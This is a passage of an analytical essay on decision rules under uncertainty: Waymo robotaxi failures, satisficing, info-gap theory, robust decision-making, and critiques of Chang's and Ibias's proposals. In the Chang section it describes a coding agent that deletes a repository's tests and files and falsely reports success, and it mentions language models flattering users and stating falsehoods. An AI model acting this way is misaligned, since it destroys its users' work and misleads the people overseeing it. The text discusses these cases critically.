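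Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society makes a related point about the design. Some of the stalled taxis were blocking one another, so clearing them may have required moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the cars and the remote workers treat each vehicle as a separate problem.

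Waymo apologised at a city hearing and said that the surge had also delayed answers on the hotline for emergency services, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. Waymo and city officials agreed that the company relied too much on firefighters and police to move disabled cars.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. Its remedy is to notify the cars when an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests, and to alert staff when requests surge. Notifying the cars is similar to giving the treat-or-refer system a blood test, because one piece of shared information resolves the same uncertainty for every car. Designers could also make the penalty for a request rise with the length of the queue, so that a car sends one only when its uncertainty is high. Either change can be made whether or not the system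 maximises a score.

### When carrying on was the mistake

Later incidents involved the opposite error. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos entered a freeway construction zone in California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways, citing repeated incursions into active construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

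Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company also issued a recall, through a software update, to correct how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. The problem with intersections shows the risk in making cars more decisive during a power cut. Treating an unlit signal as a four-way stop is correct only if no police officer is directing traffic there, and officers had to direct traffic at some San Francisco intersections in December 2025. There is no evidence that the earlier update caused the later problem. These accounts are much less detailed than the NTSB's, so we can't tell whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and then chose a bad path.

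Waymo's robotaxis have both driven into floods and blocked roads by stopping for them. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May 2026 after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and even after a software update another drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, its cars stopped on flooded streets in San Francisco and blocked intersections until the company paused its service, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Requiring the cars to be more confident that water is shallow before they continue will keep more of them out of floods but leave more of them blocking roads, and requiring less confidence will do the opposite. Better information about the water's depth could reduce both errors.

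### How often cars ask for help

To judge whether a company has set such a threshold well, outsiders would need to know how often its cars stop or ask for help, and how often they actually need to. The San Francisco power cut provides a rare public figure of about 1.9 long stops per car. This doesn't give a useful rate, because there is no comparable figure for a normal day and no record of the distance driven. The count also leaves out requests that remote workers answered within two minutes. Waymo says that only an expert review of each counted stop could establish whether the car needed help.

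California requires companies to report these stops to the Public Utilities Commission, but Waymo treats its quarterly figures as confidential and disclosed the December total voluntarily. SFMTA has asked the commission to reject such claims, because the city needs to know where the stops happen and how long they last in order to plan for a larger emergency, such as an earthquake.

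## Proposed foundations other than optimisation

Most remedies in these cases, such as telling cars where the power is out, would work whether or not the system maximises a score. Some researchers want to replace the maximising itself. Their proposals differ in what information the system needs, how it uses that information, and what it does when the information runs out.

### Taking the first option that is good enough

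The oldest proposal comes from Herbert Simon, who objected in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that economic theory expects too much of decision-makers. The theory requires them to put a value on every possible outcome, rank all the values and often know the probabilities, with no room for "unanticipated consequences". Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations in complicated situations.

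Simon's alternative, now called satisficing, starts with the options the decision-maker has thought of, the possible outcomes of each, and an aspiration level, which is the lowest acceptable score. The decision-maker examines the options one at a time and takes the first whose possible outcomes all reach that level. Satisficing uses no probabilities and doesn't compare options with each other.

Looking for a good option instead of the best one can save a great deal of work. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game can unfold in about 10²⁴ ways. When he looked only for a good move in two such positions, he had to consider fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

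Satisficing also requires less knowledge than optimising. Suppose someone has three days to sell a house, gets one offer a day and must accept the last. If every offer is equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, the best plan is to accept more than $16,250 on the first day or more than $15,000 on the second. Calculating these figures requires knowing the whole distribution of future offers. Simon's seller instead starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers arrive, until an offer is good enough.

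Simon's method treats an unexamined option as one that could lead to any outcome on the list, so the option is unacceptable until more information rules out the bad outcomes. In the treat-or-refer example, with an aspiration level of −1, the system refers the patient as long as treatment could score −20. This is a sensible default when little is known. But the list still has to be complete, because a test that rules out every other listed disease makes treatment acceptable even if the patient has an unlisted one.

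If no option is acceptable, Simon suggests that the decision-maker can lower the aspiration level or look for more options. He once gave friends and students a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could calculate. Many tried to invent a safer option. A safety-critical system would usually do better to look for a safer option than to lower its aspiration level. Suppose that in an emergency the worst outcome is −4 for referral and −20 for treatment. If the aspiration level falls gradually from −1, referral qualifies first and is also the maximin choice. If the level drops straight to −25, both options qualify and the system takes whichever it examines first.

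Satisficing reduces the optimiser's curse but does not eliminate it. Suppose 100 treatments all have a true score of −1, referral scores −0.5, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5. An optimiser picks the treatment with the highest estimate, which is 1.25 too high on average. A satisficer picks the first treatment with an estimate above −0.5, and that estimate is about 0.76 too high on average. But the satisficer is almost certain to find such a treatment, so, like the optimiser, it treats a patient it should have referred.

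### Choosing the option that tolerates the largest error

Ben-Haim (2006), in *Info-Gap Decision Theory*, defines an info-gap as the difference between what is known and what a well-founded decision would require. His method needs an estimate of the unknown quantity, a way to measure how far the truth may be from it, and a minimum acceptable result, r. The robustness of an option is

the largest error α for which the option's result is still at least r, wherever the truth lies within α of the estimate.

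The decision-maker chooses the most robust option. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* describes a second calculation, opportuneness, which concerns whether a decision can benefit from favourable surprises.

In the treat-or-refer example, suppose the estimate of p is 0.95 and the required result is an expected score. The choice then depends on the requirement:

| Required score | Largest error in p that treatment tolerates | Referral (always −0.5) | Choice |
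|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.045 | Always meets it | Refer |
| −0.5 | 0.021 | Always meets it | Refer |
| −0.3 | 0.012 | Never meets it | Treat |
| 0 | Fails even at p = 0.95 | Never meets it | Neither |

A stricter requirement can rule out the safe option and so make the system choose the riskier one. The method does have a clear way to report that no option is good enough.

Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, makes the more serious criticism that the method searches outwards from the estimate and stops at the first failure, so it ignores everything further away. Suppose two drugs depend on an unknown quantity with an estimated value of 10. Drug A works if the true value is between 7 and 13, and drug B works if it is 8 or more. Drug A tolerates an error of 3 and drug B an error of only 2, so the method picks drug A. But if the true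 value could be anything from 0 to 100, drug B works over 92% of that range and drug A over 6%. Sniedovich proves that widening the range, for example by raising its upper limit from 100 to 1,000, would not change the method's answer.

A defender can reply that the estimate is the best information available, and knowing how wrong it can be before a decision fails is useful. That is a good reason to use the method when past cases support the estimate, but Sniedovich answers that the uncertainty in such cases is not severe. At an epistemic boundary, the estimate may be almost worthless, and the method does not check for this.

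### Testing plans against many futures

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, developed robust decision-making for long-term planning. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (2013), Lempert, Popper and colleagues contrast this method with using models and data to describe a single best-estimate future. Lempert still argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) that the search for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

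Analysts start with one or more plans, a simulation, and a wide range of values for each uncertain factor. They simulate each plan in many possible futures, record where it fails, and use a statistical algorithm to find what the failures have in common. People then revise the plans and repeat the tests. The final analysis describes each plan's weaknesses and compares what different plans would gain and lose, and people choose among them.

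Suppose a water authority tests its cheapest plan in 1,000 simulated futures and runs short of water in 300. The algorithm finds that 270 of those failures are among the 320 futures in which rainfall drops by more than 8% and demand grows by more than 15%. The authority therefore adds a pipeline that it will build only if river flow stays low for several years, and the revised plan fails in 80 futures. These counts show which measurements could warn the authority that the plan is about to fail. They are not probabilities, because nobody has claimed that the 1,000 futures are equally likely.

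Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describe how seven US states used the method together to identify water-management strategies that would make the Colorado River Basin less vulnerable. They explain that conventional planning had become harder because river conditions seemed to be departing from the recent past and many places already needed most of the water they could easily get. The case shows that governments can use the method on a large, disputed problem. Because the basin will have only one future, the case cannot show that the strategies were better than those a conventional analysis would have produced.

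The repeated revision lets people add an option or a danger that the first model left out, but the simulation cannot do this for them. The method is also too slow for a decision that a car must make in a second. Engineers could still use it beforehand, for example to find the conditions under which the treat-or-refer system's threshold of 0.929 leads to many wrong treatments.

### Checking the objective before optimising it

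*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) proposes a layer of checks above the optimiser. Chang distinguishes intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal, from wisdom, the ability to judge whether to pursue it at all. In one example, a coding agent told to clean up a software repository deletes the tests and some inconvenient files, then reports success. The repository may look tidier, but it is less reliable and harder to repair.

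Before the system acts, Chang wants it to state how far ahead it counts consequences, whose interests it counts, and which losses cannot be undone. It may not quietly ignore any of these. One component uses them to rewrite the original objective, U, as

U′ = T(U; H, R, I),

where H is the time horizon, R the range of people affected and I the irreversible losses. A second component checks whether the action is permissible under legitimate authority. It might reject an action that involves deception, but allow a surgeon to cut a patient who has consented. A third resolves conflicts, and can approve the revised objective, take a reversible holding action, refer the decision or refuse. A fourth lets people change the rules, while protecting some of them from later pressure. For the coding agent, these checks might lead to moving the files into an archive instead of deleting them.

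The system also keeps six assessments separate, so a good result on one does not automatically offset a bad result on another. It applies thresholds and vetoes before ranking any options.

Chang argues that greater intelligence cannot replace this layer, because optimising harder does not give an optimiser the authority to question its fixed objective. He also points out that language models still flatter users and state falsehoods despite becoming much more capable. The first argument does not cover an optimiser that is uncertain about its objective, such as the hotel-booking program that asked its user before spending money. As for the second, we would expect the flattery and falsehoods to persist if developers kept rewarding the wrong behaviour.

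The checks also need information. A check for irreversible harm would classify a fatal overdose correctly, but the drug pump described earlier had no information that its patient's kidneys had failed, so its model did not show an overdose. There may also be no reversible holding action. A driverless car in a flooded junction, for example, can cause harm by stopping as well as by driving on. For such cases, Chang proposes taking the least bad holding action, referring the decision and keeping a record, but finding the least bad action requires ranking the actions.

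The paper gives no formulas for the six assessments and reports no experiments. Chang supports the design with eight cases, including social media, the epic of Gilgamesh and Odysseus tying himself to the mast. He says the design's effectiveness remains a claim until later work tests it. Optimisation continues below the checks, so the proposal is best understood as a way to correct an optimiser's objective and limit its actions.

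### A claimed proof that optimisers must forget

Ibias's main argument against optimisation in training is based on catastrophic forgetting, in which a system abruptly loses its ability to do an old task when it learns a new one. For example, a hospital that retrains a diagnostic system on newborns could make it worse at diagnosing adults.

Ibias claims to prove that any optimisation method that stores what it learns in weights must forget in this way when it trains on a different task. The proof assumes that two sets of weights that solve different problems give different outputs for every input. This assumption is false when a model uses different weights for different inputs.

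Suppose a system's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is zero for every diabetes case and x₂ is zero for every breast-cancer case. Training on breast cancer sets w₁ to 5. Training on diabetes then changes w₂ from 0 to 3, but leaves w₁ at 5 because w₁ has no effect on the error for diabetes cases. The system has learned a second task by minimising a loss, without changing its output for any breast-cancer case.

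The proof about forgetting also misuses an earlier theorem in the paper. Under that theorem, two different sets of weights cannot agree on both the old and the new training cases. The weights in this proof already disagree on the new cases, so the theorem does not rule out agreement on the old ones.

Real neural networks share many weights between tasks, and forgetting is a well-documented problem for them. Ibias reports that existing remedies, such as mixing old cases into the new training data, reduce forgetting but do not eliminate it. His theorem does not show that forgetting is inevitable. He accepts that a set of connected optimisers, each trained on one task, can handle several tasks, and that a method which stores its answers in a table does not forget.

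He makes a similar claim about overfitting, which happens when a system fits its training cases too closely and does badly on new ones. His proof relies on the same assumption and has equally simple counterexamples. If the true relationship is y = 2x, a system that fits y = wx to a single exact measurement finds w = 2 and predicts every new case perfectly.

As an alternative, Ibias recommends systems that build representations of the world. He trained one, called Unsupervised Cognition, to classify breast-cancer cases with an accuracy of 95.32%, then trained it on diabetes cases, where it reached 69.70%. Its accuracy on breast cancer was then unchanged, and reversing the order of training gave the same figures. Ibias calls the experiment limited. It used only two small data sets and no neural network for comparison, and a system that stored the two tasks separately would also keep its accuracy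 on the first.

Ibias reasonably demands that systems be able to say "I do not know". He argues that optimisation forces a system to answer every input, so a classifier trained on cats and dogs may label a car as a cat. But designers can make "I do not know" one of the scored outputs, as Chow's rule does. Ibias's experiments measured accuracy and forgetting, not whether his preferred system declined to answer when it should, so they provide no evidence that it would do this better than an optimiser.

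### Whether the alternatives are optimisation under another name

Some defenders of optimisation think that a sensible alternative to it is just a maximiser described differently. Info-gap theory is the clearest case. Sniedovich reports that Ben-Haim denied it was a form of maximin, arguing that the possible error has no upper limit and so there is no worst case. Sniedovich proves that it is one by redefining what counts as a decision.

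In his version, the decision-maker chooses an option together with a margin of error, α. The score is α if the option meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and an imagined opponent picks the worst value within the margin. For treatment with a required score of −0.3, a margin of 0.01 scores 0.01, but a margin of 0.02 scores 0 because p could then be 0.93, which would make the expected score of treating −0.47. The best worst-case score is 0.012, which equals the robustness in the table. The proof assumes that every option under consideration meets the requirement when the estimate is correct.

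The translation by itself proves little, because maximin is so flexible. In one of his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich describes maximin as "extremely pliable" and capable of countless instances. But info-gap theory is optimisation under the ordinary definition even without the translation, because its explicit rule is to calculate each option's robustness and choose the option with the highest score.

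Wald's complete class theorem supports a more general version of the objection. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. If there are finitely many states and acts, the loss from each act in each state is known, and the decision-maker may randomise between acts, then every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some prior. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions, and sometimes an admissible rule is only the limit of rules that minimise expected loss.

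For example, the earlier coin bet that paid 2.35 either way was not the best for any probability of heads, and a random mixture of two other bets paid more on average whichever way the coin landed. For any proposed new rule, therefore, either some maximiser would make the same choices, or another rule is at least as good in every listed state and better in at least one.

This argument is strong where its conditions hold, but at an epistemic boundary the list of states may be incomplete and the losses unknown. The theorem also covers only one decision problem at a time. In the version of Ellsberg's urn described earlier, the number of black balls is known but the split between red and yellow is not. A prior with few red balls explains the preference for black over red, and one with many red balls explains the preference for "red or yellow" over "black or yellow", but no single prior explains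 both.

Savage's representation theorem assumes that a person ranks every pair of acts consistently, including imaginary acts that assign any outcome to any state. Their preferences must obey the sure-thing principle, and the value they place on an outcome must not depend on the state in which it occurs. Their judgements of which event is more probable must not depend on the size of the prize. A further technical condition is that the states can be divided into events as improbable as we like. If all these conditions hold, exactly one probability distribution and one utility function (apart from the choice of zero and unit) make every preference agree with expected utility.

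The theorem shows that such a person chooses as if they were maximising expected utility, but it doesn't show how they actually choose. We can find out by changing the options. Suppose p is 0.95, so that treating scores −0.05, and a satisficer accepts any expected score above −0.6. The satisficer considers treatment first and treats the patient, as an optimiser would. Now add a blood test that scores 0.825 after its cost. The optimiser switches to the test, but the satisficer still treats because it stops before considering the test, so the patient gets the lower-scoring option.

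Simon anticipated the objection that a satisficer is really maximising the benefit of a decision minus the cost of searching for it. He wrote that we could speak of an optimal amount of persistence if the costs of searching were known, but argued that the decision-maker generally doesn't know them.

Savage's theorem does not apply to incomplete preferences, because it requires every pair of options to be ranked. Maximality, for example, leaves treatment and referral unranked for the patient with p between 0.85 and 0.98. They remain unranked when the value of referral rises from −0.5 to −0.4, whereas if they were equally good, any improvement to referral would make it the better option. Giving each option a single score cannot reproduce this pattern.

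A system with incomplete preferences might exchange a referral worth −0.4 for treatment, then exchange treatment for a referral worth −0.5, and end up certainly worse off. Its designers can prevent this by having it record the options it has turned down and reject anything clearly worse than one of them. They still have to decide what it does when several options remain. If it refers the patient whenever referral is among those left, it follows a fixed rule without maximising a single score.

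### What a new foundation would have to show

Satisficing and incomplete preferences show that alternatives to maximising exist, but they are not necessarily safer. A fair test would give the new system and a corrected optimiser the same records, the same options and the same access to a person. The optimiser could use any of the known corrections, such as a reserve for unlisted diseases, a range of probabilities, hard constraints or a mentor. Researchers would then present both systems with cases that neither design team had foreseen, and compare how many patients each harmed. Both systems would have to refer the same number of patients, because otherwise a system that refused every case would do best.

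A new foundation would be justified only if a system built on it could avoid harm that no corrected optimiser could avoid with the same information. That system could not know more than its data allow. In Young's example, any learner without a case from region 1 can do no better than guess. The advantage would have to come from using the available information in a way that is impossible when scoring and ranking options. Sarma's alarm, which interrupts a system without comparing rewards, comes closest to specifying such a difference, but engineers can already put a simple version of it around an optimiser.

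None of the proposals has passed a test like this. Chang has not yet tested his design, and Ibias has not measured when his preferred system declines to answer. Simon's evidence covers how people cope with limited knowledge and computing power, but it doesn't compare how well they recognise danger with how well a maximiser that can refer decisions does.

A new foundation could also be worth adopting because it is easier to check. A fixed list of acceptance tests may be simpler to verify than an optimiser that searches a billion plans for the highest score, though that depends on how complicated the tests are. But an engineer could instead keep the optimiser and put a small, fully checked shield around it.
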